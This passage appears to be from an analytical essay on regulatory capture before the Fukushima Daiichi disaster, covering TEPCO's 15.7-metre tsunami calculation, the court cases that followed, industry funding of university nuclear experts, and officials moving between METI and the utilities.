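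At a meeting that September with FEPC and a government technical body, NISA officials discussed checking every plant, because people might otherwise accuse the agency of failing to act. On 6 October a NISA official told all the utilities that the expected tsunami at some sites came within tens of centimetres of ground level, and that a higher one would disable the emergency seawater pumps and lead directly to core damage. The official asked for physical protection at plants with little margin and told the staff present to inform their senior management.

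NISA also ran a workshop on flooding, which received reports of accidents at foreign plants and a study of what a tsunami would do to Fukushima Daiichi. Miura concluded that the agency understood the danger but left the matter to the backcheck. The October warning suggests that NISA was not wholly serving the industry, but its follow-up was weak because it had made a request and set no consequence for ignoring it.

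### The calculation of 15.7 metres

TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 that the backcheck would have to take the 2002 evaluation into account. On 16 February 2008 their department presented slides at a weekend meeting of the company's leaders. The slides raised the assumed tsunami height from 5.5 metres to 7.7 metres or more, but the minutes record no discussion of the change.

Kazuhiko Yamashita, who presented the slides, later told prosecutors that the leaders had approved the plan. The High Court in the shareholders' suit did not believe this. Yamashita had spoken as a suspect, with a possible motive to share the blame, and he could describe no actual discussion, only that no one had objected.

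A TEPCO subsidiary did the full calculation by moving the fault model for the 1896 earthquake south to the waters off Fukushima and applying the engineers' own method. By about April 2008, TEPCO had the result, a maximum tsunami height of 15.707 metres above sea level.

| Level | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Design tsunami when the plant received its licence | 3.1 |
| Ground beneath the seawater pumps | 4 |
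| TEPCO's existing assumption in early 2008 | 5.5 |
| 2008 calculation, sea front of Units 1 to 4 | 9.3 |
| Ground beneath the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 | 10 |
| 2008 calculation, south side of the site | 15.7 |
| Highest flood near the main buildings in 2011 | about 15.5 |

The last two figures nearly match, but they describe different floods. In the calculation, the sea rose above the ground at the southern end of the site and left about 2.6 metres of water beside Unit 4. In 2011 it also came in from the east, and the water beside the buildings was up to 5.5 metres deep. This difference later decided the case on the state's liability.

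### The summer of 2008

On 10 June the civil engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. A wall alone would have to rise about 10 metres above the 10-metre-high ground to keep the water out, but an offshore breakwater could reduce the wall to about 3 metres. The engineers admitted that the evaluation did not clearly prove its claim, but argued that science could not rule the claim out and that some of the experts who would review the backcheck supported it. Muto asked for more information on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater and ways to protect equipment.

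At a second meeting, on 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the evaluation and to keep the old tsunami assumption until the society answered. The engineer Makoto Takao testified that he "lost heart" at this. His colleague Toshimichi Kaneto expected the society to confirm that some large tsunami was possible, so he thought the decision would only delay the company's defences. Their manager, Toshiaki Sakai, regarded it as "buying time". Yamashita told prosecutors that protecting against a 15.7-metre tsunami had seemed unrealistic, but admitted he had had no particular scientific grounds for opposing it.

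Takao's testimony also helped the defence. Under cross-examination, he said that protection was necessary but had not seemed urgent. Kaido, who wanted a conviction, reported this answer and called it a sharp contradiction.

Asking experts about a disputed theory is not unreasonable, but TEPCO commissioned the study from a society whose tsunami panel included utility researchers and whose method had left out the Fukushima source. Meanwhile, the reactors kept running without interim protection such as watertight doors.

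The delay then led to further delay. In July 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan defences. The manager responsible for equipment asked Sakai how anyone could take this to busy manufacturers when the water level was still undecided. Sakai had to agree, because the level would not be settled until the society reported.

### The last eighteen months

TEPCO did tell NISA about a different threat, presenting calculations in September 2009 for a repeat of the Jogan earthquake of 869, which geologists were reconstructing from coastal deposits. Masaru Kobayashi, who ran NISA's seismic safety office, told the government inquiry about wanting to discuss the subject properly. In the testimony that Kaido quotes, one senior colleague told Kobayashi not to do anything unnecessary, and another said Kobayashi could lose the job by getting too involved. In March 2010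 another NISA official wrote in an email that a Jogan-type tsunami might rise far above the site's ground level and that the plant could well need protection. Kaido blames pressure from METI officials who wanted to start using plutonium fuel at the plant. That is a lawyer's inference, but the testimony and the email are among the best evidence about the regulator in any of these cases.

On 3 March 2011 TEPCO staff met education ministry officials who were revising the 2002 evaluation and asked them to soften the wording on Jogan. By 8 March the draft had a new sentence saying that the data were insufficient to establish whether such earthquakes recurred. Okuyama treats this as interference in science. The ministry told the government inquiry that it would clarify misleading phrases but not alter facts. The version it published that November, rewritten after the disaster, did not include the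 softer wording TEPCO had requested.

TEPCO finally gave NISA the 15.7-metre result on 7 March 2011, nearly three years after receiving it and four days before the tsunami.

### When would protection have paid for itself?

In purely financial terms, protection is worth buying if its yearly cost is less than the cost of the accident multiplied by the accident's yearly probability. The break-even probability is therefore the yearly cost of protection divided by the cost of the accident.

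In the shareholders' suit, the Tokyo District Court put the accident's cost to TEPCO at 13.321 trillion yen: 1.615 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water, 7.083 trillion for compensation, and 4.623 trillion for decontamination and storage. If protection had cost 100 billion yen, a round figure used only for illustration, spreading that over thirty years without interest would come to about 3.3 billion yen a year. That is about 1/4,000 of the accident's cost, so the protection would pay for itself if the yearly chance of the accident was above about 1 in 4,000.

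TEPCO's own estimates in 2008 were much lower. A study it had commissioned in 2003 put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at Unit 4 slightly below 1 in 100,000 a year. At exactly 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 133 million yen a year, or about 4 billion over thirty years, which would pay for only a small seawall.

The government's evaluation leads to a very different result. Its 20% chance of an earthquake in thirty years is about 0.74% a year, or 1 in 135. Most of those earthquakes would not have flooded the reactors, because they could happen anywhere along the trench and 15.7 metres was the highest result from many model runs. But the wall would have paid for itself even if only one in thirty had. TEPCO's study had already given the evaluation half the weight, so most of the gap probably comes from the study's estimate of how many such earthquakes would send that much water to Unit 4.

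All of these figures are uncertain. The High Court noted that methods for calculating tsunami probabilities were still experimental, and that the chance of a high tsunami is not the same as the chance of a damaged core. The calculation also assumes that the protection would have worked, and it leaves out the deaths and the lost communities. TEPCO did not have to bear the whole cost. By 2022 the state had given it about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance, according to Justice Hiroyuki Kanno's opinion in the liability case. If TEPCO expected such help, it had less reason to build a wall than the country did.

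### The executives' criminal trial

DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case* reports that prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, citing insufficient evidence. Japanese law lets a panel of citizens override such a decision. On 17 July 2015 the panel decided that former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro and Muto should stand trial, and court-appointed lawyers took over the prosecution. The charge was professional negligence causing injury to 13 people in the hydrogen explosions and the deaths of 44 people through the evacuation.

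The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court dismissed the appeal on 18 January 2023. The case against Katsumata, the former chairman, ended when he died in October 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two on 5 March 2025.

The outcome depended on what the executives should have done. The prosecuting lawyers did not show that a sea wall or other works, finished in time, would have prevented the accident. They argued instead that TEPCO should have shut the plant until the work was complete. The High Court considered a shutdown drastic for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, so it required strong grounds for expecting a tsunami above 10 metres. The Supreme Court agreed that the 2002 evaluation did not provide them. The evaluation lacked positive evidence that most experts accepted, its publisher had given it a low grade,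 and government bodies had not fully adopted it. The legal scholar Masahide Maeda thought the result was to be expected from earlier negligence cases.

Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution might have had a better case based on TEPCO's failure to report the 15.7-metre result. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report it promptly to the state, which could then have ordered protection. The law required each reactor to shut for inspection at least every 13 months. Kusano reasoned that a reactor that did not comply with the order could not have passed, so all the reactors on the low ground would have been idle by March 2011. He accepted that it was uncertain whether the state would have issued the order quickly. The courts could not convict on the failure to report because the charge did not mention it.

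### The shareholders' suit

TEPCO shareholders sued former directors in 2012 on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to TEPCO, not to the evacuees. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the defendants were the three men from the criminal trial plus former president Masataka Shimizu and former managing director Akio Komori.

On 13 July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the 13.321 trillion yen. Presiding Judge Yoshihide Asakura said that they "fundamentally lacked safety awareness", according to ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022). The court thought that watertight buildings would have prevented the disaster. It also found that Komori had failed in his duty as a director, but he owed nothing because his failure began only in about July 2010, when it was probably too late for waterproofing to help.

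The Tokyo High Court reversed the award on 6 June 2025. It accepted that an accident would be catastrophic and that TEPCO had primary responsibility for safety. But it held that directors owe damages only if they could foresee the tsunami clearly enough to create a duty to act, and found that these directors could not. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) attributes the wave height of more than 15 metres to the 2002 evaluation, but that evaluation forecast only earthquakes, and the height came from TEPCO's 2008 calculation.

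The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that nobody can predict earthquakes precisely even now, so under the court's reasoning no one could ever be liable. IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster* reports that the plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. Kawai's objection is strong if courts require a confident prediction, because the worst natural hazards often have the fewest past examples.

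### The state's liability

Residents also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant. Four of these cases reached the Supreme Court together, and in three of them the high courts had ruled against the state, according to the industry association JAIF. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court decided for the state by three votes to one.

The majority assumed that the minister had ordered protection based on the 2002 evaluation and asked whether that would have prevented the accident, without deciding whether the state should have foreseen the tsunami. It reasoned that Japanese plants before 2011 were protected by keeping the sea off the site, so TEPCO would probably have built a wall, strongest in the south-east, to stop the tsunami it had calculated in 2008. The actual tsunami came from a far larger earthquake than the evaluation had forecast and arrived from the east as well as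 the south-east, so the majority concluded that it would probably have flooded the site anyway.

Kusano, who also sat on this court, went further and asked what would have happened if the smaller tsunami had struck an unprotected plant. The reactors would probably have kept their power or soon recovered it, partly by luck. Unit 4 had no fuel in its core that day, and Unit 3 happened to be drawing electricity through Unit 2. Kusano expressed horror that the outcome could depend on such coincidences.

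Miura, in dissent, thought the minister should have ordered protection by about July 2003. A wall would take years to build, so the company would have needed something quicker in the meantime, and engineers already knew how to seal doors and openings. The tsunami did no significant damage to the outer walls and pillars of the main buildings, so sealing the rooms that held the emergency power equipment would probably have saved the equipment. Even an inadequate wall would have reduced the flood.

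Miura also rejected the state's claim that it lacked the legal power to order such changes to a plant's basic design. The Electricity Business Act let the minister order repairs or suspend a plant that did not meet technical standards, and those standards covered tsunamis. If that reading is right, the usual explanation, that regulators could not order a backfit, is at least partly an excuse. The majority did not rule on the point.

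I find Miura's account of the physical protection more convincing because he considers what would have kept the generators dry. The majority's answer holds only if TEPCO would have done no more than was customary, even under a direct order.

Lower courts have followed the majority's approach. On 26 January 2024 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the state was not liable whether or not it could have foreseen the tsunami. That judgment and seven others became final on 22 January 2026, when the Supreme Court issued its decisions in the cases, according to a list by the education ministry (MEXT), *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026). The eight suits had about 1,900 plaintiffs at the high-court stage.

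TEPCO's own liability to residents was never in much doubt, because a nuclear operator must pay compensation even if it was not at fault. Seven civil judgments nevertheless found the company at fault on the same evidence as the criminal trial, according to 2022 slides by Kaido, who was again writing as a lawyer for one side.

### What a verdict can tell us about capture

None of these courts had to decide whether NISA served the industry. The criminal courts asked whether particular people were guilty beyond reasonable doubt. An executive can lack the knowledge needed for a conviction even when the regulator is thoroughly captured, and capture may make an acquittal more likely. The Supreme Court doubted the 2002 evaluation partly on the ground that the nuclear safety authorities had not fully adopted it. If they held back because of the industry's influence, capture contributed to the acquittals.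 Miura similarly complained that the 2022 majority had judged what was necessary by the thinking of people who had neglected the problem for years.

This argument only partly works, because the disaster council and the Cabinet Office's disaster section also doubted the evaluation, and neither regulated nuclear plants.

Had the 13-trillion-yen award survived, it would have shown that directors failed in their duty to their own company. That can happen under a strict regulator too, so the award would not have proved capture. TEPCO's long silence about the 15.7-metre result might even count against capture, since a company that expected leniency from its regulator would have had little reason to withhold the number. In February 2011, Takao told Muto that a NISA examiner had warned that operators might receive instructions once the revised evaluation came out.

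Kusano's idea that a prompt report would have stopped the reactors also depends on the regulator's willingness to act. NISA had known about the Jogan calculations since September 2009 but never ordered TEPCO to protect the plant.

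## Industry money and university nuclear engineers

NISA and the NSC both relied on panels of university engineers to help judge nuclear plants, and some of those engineers ran laboratories that took money from the companies under review. Reporters spent much of 2012 finding out how much they had received. The payments turned out to be common and legal, and most were modest. It is much harder to tell whether the money changed anyone's advice.

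### How the money reached a laboratory

The simplest way for a company to fund a professor's research was a designated donation, which it gave to the university for that professor's work. Professors had to tell the university how they spent the money but did not have to report to the company, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Experts on nuclear panel got funds from power industry*. A company could also commission specific work, or do joint research with the university and pay part of the cost.

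The second part of Kamikawa's 2016 study of TEPCO's power describes all three kinds of funding and says that ministries and their agencies also paid the same researchers. A professor who gave up all company grants might therefore still have depended on a public body that wanted nuclear power to succeed.

Some money went through associations. Kansai Electric and other companies founded the Kansai nuclear council (Kansai Genshiryoku Kondankai) in 1956, and a Kansai Electric vice-president chaired it until January 2012. Asahi Shimbun's *Fukui nuclear panel members took utility-linked grants* found that the council had given 58.95 million yen to at least 37 professors and researchers at four universities in the five fiscal years to March 2011. The council had 63 companies and 74 researchers as members, but it did not publish their names or its grants.

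FEPC, the utilities' federation, also used an intermediary, paying for radiation scientists' flights and hotels through another radiation organisation. One of the scientists confirmed this in the Associated Press article *Japan scientists took utility money*.

Whole institutes also received donations. Asahi Shimbun's *Power industry donated millions to influential research agency* reported that the industry gave the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state research body, 250 million yen over the four fiscal years to March 2012. FEPC agreed the total with the agency and divided most of it among the utilities according to how much electricity each generated. The agency supplied 15 of the NSC's 89 commissioners and examiners, more than the University of Tokyo did.

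### Endowed chairs, before the accident and in 2026

The largest sums went to endowed chairs, university posts or small research groups that a donor funds for a fixed number of years. Kamikawa counted three at the University of Tokyo that TEPCO funded alone, for 395 million yen between October 2007 and September 2013. TEPCO, construction firms and other companies jointly funded three more for a total of over 300 million yen. One of the chairs covered the "social engineering" of the nuclear fuel cycle. Kansai Electric, Hitachi and others paid 200 million yen for another chair. TEPCO also funded chairs or research at other universities, including Keio and the Tokyo Institute of Technology.

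The University of Tokyo's list of endowed chairs for 1 April 2026 no longer includes TEPCO or any other regional utility among the donors, and none of its 54 chairs and 30 research units is in nuclear engineering. Companies with nuclear businesses still fund work in other fields. J-POWER, which was building a nuclear plant at Oma when the Fukushima accident happened, Toshiba's energy company, Hitachi and three other firms are together paying 121.5 million yen over five years for a chair in power networks. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a reactor maker, is one of eight donors to a chair in artificial intelligence and one of eight to a research unit on service quality. Google alone is paying 4 million dollars for a chair in large language models.

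Kansai Electric's old chair probably continues under the name Power Frontier, whose 2008–2013 term also cost 200 million yen. Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric, two of the original donors, still support it, but Kansai Electric does not. The list suggests that utilities no longer want their names on chairs at the country's best-known university, or that the university no longer wants them there. The list leaves out contracts and joint projects, so it cannot show that the industry has stopped paying for research.

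### Who had to disclose what before 2012

The public bodies that chose these experts often did not ask about industry money. The Atomic Energy Commission did not require members of its policy task force to report donations, and neither did Fukui, the prefecture with the most reactors, for members of its safety panel. The professors' universities had the figures but released them only on request.

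Asahi Shimbun filed information requests with a series of universities and generally received five years of donation figures. The donations that reporters could trace came after the NSC decided in 1993 that plants need not plan for long blackouts, and after the civil engineers published their tsunami method in 2002. They are therefore no evidence either way about who was paying the experts when those decisions were made.

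### What the newspapers found

Asahi Shimbun's *Nuclear watchdog members received donations from energy sector* (January 2012) reported the widest search, which covered the NSC's five commissioners and the 84 members of its examination committees. Japan Press Weekly's *Nuclear energy businesses also funded NSC members* (2012) summarised a smaller search by *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. As an opposition party's paper, *Akahata* had a political interest in the story, but its sums are of the same order as Asahi Shimbun's. All figures below are for the five fiscal years from April 2006 to March 2011.

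| Recipients | Million yen | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 NSC commissioners and 22 of 84 examiners | about 85 | Asahi Shimbun |
| 20 NSC examiners, counting only money received after they took their posts | at least 60 | Asahi Shimbun |
| NSC members working on safety standards | at least 33.47 | Japan Press Weekly |
| Three professors on the Atomic Energy Commission's policy task force | 18.39 | Asahi Shimbun |
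| Five of the 12 members of Fukui's safety panel | 14.9 | Asahi Shimbun |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The first article says that a third of the NSC's experts took donations, but 24 out of 89 is 27%. Those 24 received 85 million yen in total, or about 700,000 yen each per year (roughly 9,000 dollars at the exchange rate the newspaper used).

Haruki Madarame, the NSC's chairman, had received 4 million yen from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries between 2006 and 2009, while he was a professor at the University of Tokyo. Another commissioner, Seiji Shiroya, took 100,000 yen from Nuclear Fuel Industries, a company the NSC inspected, while he was an examiner and a professor at Kyoto University. He also received 3.1 million yen from a regional branch of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association.

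The Fukui figures attracted attention because the panel was about to advise on restarting two reactors at Kansai Electric's Oi plant, which would be the first to resume operation after the accident. Four panel members had received 7.9 million yen from the Kansai council. The fifth, Toshiyuki Meshii of the University of Fukui, had received 5 million yen from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which built the Oi plant, and 2 million from Japan Atomic Power, which ran another plant in the prefecture. Three of the five took money after joining the panel.

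### The NRA's rules for advisers

The NRA, which replaced NISA and the NSC in September 2012, adopted a rule on outside advisers the following month and amended it in March 2013. Under the amended rule, advisers must declare three things from the previous three years:

- any job with a utility, a reactor maker or an organisation that they control or mainly fund;
- personal pay of 500,000 yen or more in one year from any one of these;
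- donations to the adviser's research or laboratory, with the donor and the amount.

The form also covers commissioned and joint research. The NRA publishes the answers after appointing the adviser. No answer disqualifies an adviser from working on general questions, such as what the safety standards should be. An adviser is disqualified from reviewing a particular plant by a job with the company concerned or by pay from it above the threshold. Anyone who took part in an earlier review is also disqualified from a panel re-examining it. The NRA may make an exception where experts are scarce, but must publish its reason.

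Research money never disqualifies an adviser from reviewing a plant. An adviser who earned 500,000 yen in lecture fees from a plant's owner could not normally review that plant, but one whose laboratory had received 20 million yen from the same owner could. The distinction has some logic, because research money is not personal income. But a professor's standing depends on having a well-equipped and staffed laboratory, so the rule exempts the kind of money a university engineer may care about most.

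The NRA's 2014 rule for its two permanent review committees is stricter about jobs, though members still only have to declare research money. Again with exceptions, it bars anyone who works for nuclear operators, their subsidiaries, three industry bodies or the three big reactor makers, or who did so in the previous three years.

Parliament must consent to the appointment of NRA commissioners. When the upper house's environment committee approved the bill creating the NRA, it asked the government to send three years of funding data with each nomination. In its paper on the first five nominees, the government reported nothing for four of them. The fifth, Toyoshi Fuketa, had worked at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency on joint projects with fuel companies and Mitsubishi. The agency had received 900,000 yen in research costs for one of those projects.

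All these declarations are self-reported. In August 2017 the NRA's secretariat corrected three years of figures for Shinsuke Yamanaka, a member of one of its review committees. The original declaration had left out some research contracts and overstated others, and both houses of parliament had already received the figures with Yamanaka's nomination. Yamanaka had pointed out the mistake, and nobody else seems to have caught it first. The adviser form was still in use in February 2026, when a Saitama University professor declared no such ties.

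### The 2012 standards team

The first big test of the rule came within weeks. The NRA had set up a team of officials and six outside experts to write new safety standards. On 2 November 2012 it published the experts' declarations, which showed that four of the six had taken industry money. News agencies disagreed about who had received the most.

CBS News' *Japan nuke safety team took money from utility*, an Associated Press story, reports that Akio Yamamoto of Nagoya University received 27.14 million yen over three years, including 6.28 million from a TEPCO subsidiary, and that Akira Yamaguchi of Osaka University received 10 million, including 3 million from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. AFP's *Nuclear industry funded Japan's safety experts* (2012), which relied on the Japanese agency Kyodo, reverses the two totals. It also reports that Yutaka Abe of Tsukuba University received 5 million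 yen and Tomoyuki Sugiyama of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency received 3 million.

The Associated Press version is very probably right. *Akahata* examined the same declarations and made its own information requests. According to Japan Press Weekly's *Nuclear regulatory experts receive donations from nuclear power industries* (2012), the newspaper found that Mitsubishi had given Yamaguchi 1 million yen a year since 2009, which fits the 3 million in the Associated Press account. It also found that Yamaguchi had taken money from Japan Atomic Power, the company that Kyodo linked to Yamamoto. In a 2021 declaration to the NRA, Yamamoto listed contract research for TEPCO Systems, so that laboratory certainly had a TEPCO subsidiary as a client later on.

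The totals don't match either. Kyodo's four sums come to about 45 million yen, but *Akahata* counted 51.72 million in the NRA's papers and reached 58.96 million by adding sums it had found itself. The additional 7 million suggests that the declarations were incomplete or that *Akahata* had included earlier years.

The NRA (原子力規制委員会) replied that it had chosen the experts according to its rules. AFP stated that the NRA had no rules for disqualifying experts because of such payments. This is correct for a team writing general standards, but too broad for reviews of particular plants under the amended rule. Sugiyama has since become an NRA commissioner. In a declaration the NRA published in September 2025, Sugiyama reported no donations from nuclear operators in the previous three years.

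### What a million yen meant to a laboratory

A gift of 1 million yen a year was typical of the larger donations. Its importance depends on the laboratory's other funding. The NRA's declarations show only part of that funding, because they cover industry money but not university funds or government projects.

Yamamoto's declaration of April 2024 lists every industry contract for fiscal years 2021 to 2023. They total about 17.6 million yen, or 5.9 million a year. A gift of 1 million yen would equal 17% of the yearly average, but a smaller share of the laboratory's whole budget, which would also include public money.

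The same gift could matter much more to another expert. Mitsubishi had been giving Abe 1 million yen a year since 2006, and Abe's industry money totaled 5 million yen. If that total covered three years and included Mitsubishi's gifts, they made up 60% of it. For Yamaguchi the share was about 30%. Yamamoto, who had taken the most money of the four, was therefore probably the least dependent on any gift of that size. Newspapers ranked the experts by total sum, which is a poor guide to how much they depended on any one donor.

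Yamamoto's 2024 declaration also shows how easily a search can miss industry money. It reports no donations, so a reporter who asked Nagoya University only about designated donations, as Asahi Shimbun asked other universities in 2012, would have put Yamamoto among the experts without industry funding.

### The recipients' defence

Most of the recipients said that the money was legal, paid for research and had not affected their judgement. Many NSC members said they had spent it on travel, equipment and supplies. Kazutoshi Nishimoto, a welding specialist on the Fukui panel who had received 3.6 million yen, called the research purely neutral and felt no guilt. Madarame said the donations had not changed any decision but agreed that the public should be able to see every donation. Meshii wanted the panel to decide whether taking such money was proper.

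The first two claims hold up. Nobody accused these professors of breaking a law or keeping the money, and universities had to account for it. The claim that the gifts came without conditions is partly right, since a donor who receives no report cannot easily control how a professor uses the money. But a company that renews a gift each year can also stop, and both sides know this without anyone saying so. Mitsubishi kept giving money to Abe and Yamaguchi even after the accident.

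Companies paid for research but required no results, which raises the question of why they paid. The Kansai council said it wanted to improve research, and FEPC said its gifts to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency supported research and training. A former senior utility official was more candid, telling Asahi Shimbun that FEPC had to keep up a good relationship with the agency because it was involved in safety regulation and worked closely with the government. One anonymous remark about an institute does not prove what companies wanted from individual professors, but it shows that at least one insider saw the gifts as more than support for science.

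The recipients could not confirm the third claim, that the money had no effect. Nishimoto could know what the money had bought but not what Nishimoto would have thought without it. The size of the gifts counts somewhat in the recipients' favour, since it is hard to believe that many professors sold their opinion on reactor safety for 700,000 yen a year in laboratory supplies. Any effect more likely came through regular contact. The Kansai council brought 74 researchers into an association with the companies whose plants some of them reviewed, and that may have influenced them more than its grants did.

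### Buying opinions or funding people who agreed

A company that wants friendly experts can look for professors who already think nuclear power is safe and fund more of their research. This may be as bad for public debate as using money to change professors' opinions, because it gives one side well-equipped laboratories, and officials looking for "leading experts" then find mostly that side. Barring funded experts from panels should improve the advice if money changes opinions, but if companies only fund professors who already agree with them, the replacements may well give the same advice.

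The best-documented case is the Atomic Energy Commission task force that was revising national nuclear policy after the accident. Its industry-funded professors were Satoru Tanaka of the University of Tokyo (4 million yen), Yamaguchi (8.24 million) and Hajimu Yamana of Kyoto University (6.15 million). At an October 2011 meeting, a member said most Japanese people wanted to depend less on nuclear power. Tanaka called for a calm look at the medium and long term, and Yamaguchi said the newest reactors had become safer. In November, when another member called nuclear fuel recycling a clear failure, Yamana argued for continuing with fast breeder reactors. Hideyuki Ban, a task force member from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, complained that the three spoke only in favour of nuclear power, as if the accident had not happened.

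These remarks show what the three believed, or at least were willing to say in public. One would also expect such remarks from people who had spent their careers on reactors and fuel. Yamana received 500,000 yen from the Kansai council in February 2011, three months after the government set up the task force, but nothing suggests that Yamana had opposed breeder reactors before then.

Dates alone are a weak test for the NSC as well. Its examiners received 60 million yen after their appointments, but an examiner who had held the post throughout the five years could not have received it at any other time. Yearly figures would show whether donations to a professor rose when they joined a committee, which would suggest that donors were paying for the position. Madarame testified for a utility in 2007, in the middle of Mitsubishi's gifts, so these figures can't show whether the opinion or the money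 came first.

A better test would compare the comments that funded and unfunded examiners on the same NSC committees made about the same plant. One could also check whether funded experts were easier on their own donors than on other companies, or whether professors who criticised a plant lost grants the next year. Evidence of how critics were treated would come largely from career records. Asahi Shimbun ran none of these checks, and its articles don't link any particular gift to a vote or a changed opinion.

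The search found no recorded donations to about three-quarters of the NSC's commissioners and examiners. Even allowing for contracts it missed, gifts to individuals are unlikely to have been the main reason the NSC was lenient. The unfunded majority could presumably have objected, but they either did not want to or did not succeed.

### The federation's files on radiation experts

The closest link between industry money and expert advice concerns radiation limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a charity based in Canada, recommends limits that many governments follow. It assumes that any exposure to radiation carries some health risk. Eight Japanese scientists were members in 2012, and ICRP members sat on the Japanese government panels that set radiation policy. After the accident, their advice affected which families had to leave and whether children could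 play outside.

The Diet commission obtained FEPC's internal records and disclosed the travel payments in one sentence of its roughly 600-page report. Hisako Sakiyama, a doctor on the commission, pointed the sentence out to the Associated Press. According to the commission, the utilities had been pressing the ICRP's Japanese members for lenient limits since at least 2007. In the files, FEPC officials rejoiced that their views were appearing in those members' statements. Sakiyama concluded that the utilities' claims had become the rule.

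This is stronger evidence than any of the university donations, because it combines a payment, a stated aim and a result that pleased the payer. Ohtsura Niwa, the only Japanese scientist on the ICRP's main committee, acknowledged that the industry paid for travel but denied that the payments influenced the science. Niwa said the costs added up and that members flew economy class except on very long flights.

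Niwa's defence is more plausible for some members than for others. Kazuo Sakai, who doubted that low doses do any harm, had worked from 1999 to 2006 at a research institute funded by the utilities, and had taken their money for research on that subject. Sakai said that before taking the job, he had expected pressure to produce research that suited the industry, and had made it clear that nobody would improperly influence the science. That history makes it unlikely that a few plane tickets changed his mind, but it also means that the industry had supported this line of research for years before the lobbying in the files. The ICRP kept its official position that no dose is free of risk.

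FEPC's officials may also have exaggerated their success, as lobbyists tend to do when reporting to their employers. Comparing drafts of the Japanese members' statements from before and after FEPC approached them would show whether any wording changed, as the education ministry's March 2011 drafts on the Jogan earthquake did.

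## Careers, job changes and the exclusion of critics

A job was worth more than most of the grants and air fares that the utilities paid for. An official who joined a power company in their fifties could expect years of extra salary, and a researcher who was never promoted lost far more than the value of a million-yen donation. Personnel records are good evidence of who moved where, but they cannot show whether anyone regulated more leniently in the hope of a post or kept quiet for fear of losing one.

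### From the ministry to the utilities

In spring 2011, after the accident revived criticism of *amakudari*, METI counted its retired officials who had joined electricity suppliers. It found that over 50 years, 68 of its former elite officials had taken top positions at the 12 suppliers it oversaw, according to The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex-bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011). Five had gone to TEPCO, and 13 held senior posts across the 12 companies at the time of the survey.

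About two weeks earlier, the Communist Party had published a lower count by its legislator Tetsuya Shiokawa. He found that 45 former METI officials had sat on the boards of ten utilities, and that six of the officials still held executive posts (Japan Press Weekly, *Ex-METI officials parachute into not only TEPCO but other power companies*, 2011). The party probably left out posts below board level and the two electricity wholesalers in METI's survey. It opposed nuclear power and had a reason to exaggerate, but its count was still below the ministry's own.

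Both counts give TEPCO five former officials. In the party's figures, Tohoku Electric and Kyushu Electric had taken six each, so the largest utility did not take the most. According to a press report reposted by Transcend, TEPCO got the most senior officials, while lower-ranking ones went to smaller companies. Four former top officials of the ministry served in succession as TEPCO vice-presidents between 1959 and 2010. Yukio Edano, METI's minister after the accident, acknowledged that one vice-presidency had long been reserved for the ministry's retirees. The succession is better evidence than the totals because it suggests a standing arrangement, in which officials still at the ministry could expect the job to be available when they retired.

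Toru Ishida's move from METI to TEPCO caused the most anger in 2011. Ishida had headed METI's energy agency and drafted the 2010 plan for fourteen new reactors. He left the ministry in summer 2010 and became a senior adviser to TEPCO the following January, according to The Japan Times' *METI hit for amakudari habits that put retirees in Tepco* (2011). Japan Press Weekly reports that until the law changed in 2007, officials could not take such posts within two years of leaving, so the old rule would apparently have blocked his move. He resigned once it became public. Ishida had worked on energy supply, not inspection, but NISA was attached to the same agency, and its officials belonged to the same ministry.

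Kazuo Matsunaga, METI's vice-minister during the meltdowns, and Tetsuhiro Hosono, then head of the energy agency, still found well-paid work after retiring, according to the article *2 key industry ministry bureaucrats landed lucrative jobs after retirement*.

What the companies got in return is less clear. Colignon and Usui, who study *amakudari* across Japanese government, cite scholars who think it holds the bureaucracy, parliament and business together. On that view, a retired official could help the ministry influence a company just as easily as help the company get more lenient treatment from the ministry.

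In *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?* (2001), Akiyoshi Horiuchi and Katsutoshi Shimizu studied regional banks that had put retired regulators on their boards. They found that banks with former Finance Ministry officials tended to be less sound, and concluded that the practice had weakened supervision. This evidence comes from another industry, and the banks' weakness may partly explain the hiring, since a bank in trouble has the most to gain from hiring a former regulator.

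Repeating the test on nuclear power would be hard because it requires some companies that hired no officials, and most of the utilities had hired five or six each. The small differences between them show no clear pattern. Tohoku Electric had hired one more official than TEPCO, but its Onagawa plant came through the same tsunami without a meltdown.

### From the industry into public office

People also moved from industry to the regulators. The Washington Times (2011) described a "free-spinning revolving door" between the regulators and the utilities, but good figures for industry staff at NISA, the NSC or their technical support body are much scarcer than figures for *amakudari*. The Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房), in its yearly count, recorded 2,352 people from private companies working for the national government on fixed terms in 2011 and 3,241 in 2021. These totals cover every ministry, so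 they show only that borrowing company staff was an ordinary practice.

Even an exact number for NISA would need careful interpretation, because a regulator can learn a great deal from an engineer who has spent fifteen years building reactors. The danger is greatest when that engineer reviews a former employer's work or expects to return to that company. A useful count would therefore record each person's previous company, duties at the regulator and next job.

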